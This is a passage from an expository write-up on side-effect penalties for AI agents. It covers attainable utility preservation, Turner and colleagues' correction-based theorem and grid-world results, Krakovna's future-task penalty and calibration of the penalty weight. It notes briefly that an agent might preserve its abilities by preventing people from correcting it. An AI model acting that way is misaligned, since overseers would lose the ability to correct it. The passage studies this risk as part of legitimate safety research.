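A stronger assumption does produce a separation. In the resource model from *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, suppose the proxy is right as long as the attributes it omits don't change. In Neth's example, the proxy counts happiness but not beauty. Both start at 3, and fully optimising the proxy lowers utility from 6 to about 4.25. If the robot has to leave beauty at 3, it can raise happiness to about 3.58, and utility rises to 6.58, close to the best possible 6.64. In his thesis, Hadfield-Menell lists impact minimisation as a theoretical remedy for incomplete proxies. But in this example the robot has to know that the proxy leaves out beauty. Attainable utility preservation replaces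 that knowledge with random goals, in the hope that protecting them will also protect beauty.

Alex Turner told AXRP in 2021 that when he wrote the original paper, he had no formal explanation of why this should work. Informally, the ability to do one thing often goes along with the ability to do another, since an agent that dies can do neither. He said that a single auxiliary goal had been enough in fairly large environments, and that the goals should be similar in type to the proxy. Random goals about the positions of individual air molecules, for example, would be a poor guide to what people care about.

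### Correction at a later date

The penalty makes most sense if someone is going to correct the agent. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) presents reward design as a repeated game in which a designer specifies a reward, watches the agent and then improves the reward. Correction comes too late if the agent has already made the right outcome impossible. Turner said on AXRP that the method implicitly relies on the agent accepting correction, because otherwise the agent will keep pursuing a modest version of the wrong goal.

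In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) turned this idea into a theorem. In their model, the agent begins with a probability distribution over true rewards. It learns nothing more about the true reward until a random time, which its actions can't affect, when the designer tells it the true reward in full. They prove that the best policy maximises the expected return under the average reward before that time plus the expected return from acting optimally afterwards. The second term depends on how well the agent can pursue a range of goals from the state it is in when it learns the true reward.

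In the vase example, the robot loses 2 points on the short route and 4 on the detour. Suppose that after the errand the designer may ask the robot to arrange flowers in the vase, which would be worth 10 points. Breaking the vase saves 2 points now but loses 10 if she asks, so the robot should take the detour if the probability that she asks is above 20%.

If the correction has a fixed probability p of arriving at each step, the agent can find the best policy by solving an ordinary MDP. In one form of the solution, which resembles attainable utility preservation, the agent maximises the average reward minus a weighted penalty. The penalty is the attainable value the agent has lost compared with following a policy such as doing nothing, averaged over the possible true rewards. Its weight is p/(1 − p), which is 0.11 if p is 0.1 and 1 if p is 0.5. This suggests a meaning for λ, which otherwise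 looks arbitrary.

The two penalties still differ. If an action makes the agent 3 points better at one goal and 3 points worse at another, equally likely goal, the gain and loss cancel in the derived penalty, whereas attainable utility preservation counts a change of 3. If the action makes the agent better at both goals, the derived objective adds a bonus, while attainable utility preservation still subtracts a penalty. That bonus could be dangerous outside the model because, as Turner and colleagues point out, a real agent might preserve its abilities by preventing people from correcting it. They also say that they have not derived any existing penalty as a solution to their problem.

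Their theorem also contains an exact version of the proxy-closeness assumption, which is that the proxy equals the average of the true rewards the designer might have. If this holds and no correction ever comes, the agent can't do better than follow the proxy literally. In this model, then, only the prospect of correction gives the agent a reason to depart from the proxy. The assumption fails even in the simple garden example, where the proxy gives lava −1 but the average over the robot's candidates is −2.5. Inverse reward design could supply the right average, along with the distribution over true rewards that Turner and colleagues call hard to specify.

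They tested attainable utility preservation by this standard in two small grid worlds, Options and Damage. In Options, the agent could irreversibly push a crate into a corner on its way to a goal. In Damage, it could bump into a person pacing back and forth. They corrected the agent after ten steps and scored it on its true return up to then plus the best return it could still achieve.

| True reward | Options: advantage over literal agent | Damage: advantage over literal agent |
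|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random rewards, mean | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| 1,000 random rewards, median | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| Reach the goal without the side effect | 472 | 495 |
| The negative of that reward | −2 | −20 |

With random true rewards, the penalised agent did better in 78% of cases in Options but only 49% in Damage, and Turner and colleagues are unsure why the results differ. They call the large advantages in the third row unsurprising, since the method's designers built it to pass those tests. The last row is more informative, because the agent stayed almost as able as the literal one to pursue the opposite goal. The experiments support a separation when a correction is certain to arrive. They don't test whether people write proxies close to the average true reward, because the proxy was 1 on the goal and 0 elsewhere.

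Krakovna's later work makes a similar assumption without a correction. As she explained on AXRP, side effects matter because people will want to do other things in the same environment. If nobody were going to use the room after the robot crossed it, the designer wouldn't need to care about the vase. She derived a penalty from unknown future tasks, and in deterministic environments it is equivalent to one she had earlier proposed on intuitive grounds.

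The agent also needs to know which losses it causes. If it gained reward just for keeping future tasks possible, it might take away a sandwich that someone was about to eat. Krakovna therefore credits the agent only for tasks that would still have been possible if it had followed a default policy, such as doing nothing.

The choice of default affects whether a penalty helps. Attainable utility preservation compares each action with doing nothing from the current state. In one of Krakovna's examples, a robot opens the front door to go shopping, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will wreck the house. Once the door is open, closing it counts as a change from the default, so the penalty discourages the action that would protect future tasks. Comparing with never having opened the door would avoid this, but that kind of comparison can lead an agent to undo the good it was supposed to do.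 Krakovna described the right choice of default as an open problem.

She also doubted that any useful penalty could be neutral about human values. If a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool, it matters whether the water was ordinary or special, and that depends only on the owner's preferences. A penalty can include such preferences, for instance by giving some future options more weight than others, but then somebody has to infer them, which is the problem inverse reward design addresses.

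*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the weight λ while the agent is running, instead of deriving it from a model of the designer. It does this with conformal methods, a family of statistical techniques for keeping error rates near a target. It also extends the penalty from attainable values to arbitrary scoring functions. This gives a finite-sample guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Such a guarantee suits frequent, small harms, such as a robot scuffing the furniture, but offers much less protection against a harm that is unacceptable even once.
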